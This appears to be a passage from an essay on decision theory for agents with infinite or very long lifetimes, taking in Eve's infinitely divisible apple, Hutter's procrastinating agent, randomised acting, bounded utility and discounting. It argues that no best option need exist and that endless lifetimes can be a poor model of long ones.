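Eve ends up worse off without making any false assumption about her later choices, unlike the man in Purgatory. Taking any one piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first twenty pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

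Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational throughout and suffers only because she can't bind herself. Meacham objects that this excuses the theory too easily, since Eve knows beforehand that following it will get her expelled. He rejects the general principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it affects only agents who can't bind themselves. He also notes that "binding" could mean either having an extra option that settles the outcome now, like the contract for the wine, or having the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because carrying out the plan would mean departing from the theory when the time came.

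I see no reason in these cases to think that a long-lived agent can always bind itself. A contract, for example, may lose its force once the court that would enforce it is gone.

Binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve resolves to refuse all later pieces but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in to each, she is certain to take infinitely many, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier.

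Hutter's agent would benefit from the same weakness. If it always decided to wait but had a one in ten million chance of acting by mistake at each step, it would be certain to act eventually, and its expected reward would be above 0.99999.

### Acting at random

An agent could build in such mistakes on purpose, by acting at each step with a fixed probability. Suppose a prize is worth 2 units on the first day and doubles every day. Each morning the agent tosses a fair coin and takes the prize if the coin lands heads. It has a 1/2 chance of getting 2 units, a 1/4 chance of getting 4, a 1/8 chance of getting 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a famous gamble with these payouts, for which standard decision theory seems to recommend paying any finite fee.

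With the coin, the agent takes the prize at some point with probability 1, but the prize is often small. Half the time the agent gets only 2 units, and its chance of getting more than 1,000 is 1 in 512.

Nor is a fair coin the best choice. These are the results for different daily chances of acting:

| Chance of acting each day | Average wait (days) | Median prize (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 128 |
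| 1/100 | 100 | about 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 0 | for ever | 0 |

The expected prize is infinite in both of the first two rows, so we can't use it to rank them, but the smaller chance of acting gives better odds of exceeding any given amount. The agent should therefore always prefer a still smaller chance, as long as it isn't zero, which is the original problem with probabilities in place of dates.

An agent that maximises its expected prize will also ignore the coin. If the coin lands heads on the tenth day, the agent can take 1,024 units or resume tossing the next day, and resuming has an infinite expected prize. Randomising therefore works only for an agent that can commit to obeying the coin, and such an agent could have committed to a date instead.

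### Limiting how much a reward can be worth

Limiting how much any prize can be worth to the agent removes infinite expectations. Arntzenius and colleagues would accept such a limit only as a last resort, and call this kind of restriction a "craven line of retreat". The limit also wouldn't be enough, because Hutter's agent and Eve both get into trouble even though his agent's rewards never exceed 1 and her whole apple is worth only 1. If a prize of x units is worth 1 − 1/x, the doubling prize is worth 1/2 on the first day, 3/4 on the second and 7/8 on the third, so waiting still looks better every day.

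A limit does reduce what the agent can lose by acting. By the twentieth day, it has less than a millionth of a unit still to gain by waiting, so "good enough" has a clear meaning. Without a limit, the agent gives up an unlimited amount whenever it acts.

Discounting instead removes the discontinuity by making acting in the very distant future worth almost as little as never acting. This works only if the weights fall faster than the rewards grow. With the doubling prize and no limit on value, an agent with γ = 0.99 would wait for ever. It would take the prize only if γ were below 1/2, and it would then take the 2 units on the first day.

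### Which assumption to give up

The mistake is to assume that there must be a best option. Arntzenius and colleagues show this with a single choice in which God offers to let you live for any finite time you name. If a longer life is always better, every answer is worse than some other answer, even though you choose only once and your life will end. They suggest ranking the answers without calling any of them the rational one. Asking for two years is better than asking for one, and if the value of a life has an upper limit, asking for a very large number of years will get you close to it.

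Hutter's agent can be judged in the same way. Acting at step 1,000 is better than acting at step 10 and much better than never acting. Step 1,001 would have given about a millionth more reward, but this is a weak criticism because every possible choice has a better one after it. The agent should pick a late step, commit to it if it can, and accept that the exact number is arbitrary.

Undiscounted valuation still ranks all the agent's plans sensibly in these cases, with never acting last. No plan ranks highest, but that is no more a fault in the ranking than the lack of a largest number is a fault in counting. There may be other reasons to discount, but choosing a discount factor only to get a date for acting makes an arbitrary choice look calculated.

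These cases show that an endless life can be a bad model of a very long one. An agent with 10,000 steps gets 0.9999 by acting at the last step, but an agent that follows the limit of such plans waits forever and gets nothing. So a designer who doesn't know how long a program will run can't safely set its lifetime to infinity. The cases don't show that an endless life is incoherent, since the same difficulty arises in Eve's two minutes and in the choice of a finite lifespan.

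A huge finite lifetime may be no safer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* leaves open whether the choice of lifetime matters much once it is large enough, and suggests 2^65,536 steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits, as an example. In Hutter's first example, a program that planned for exactly that many steps would have a best time to act, but that time would be the last step, which no real program could reach.
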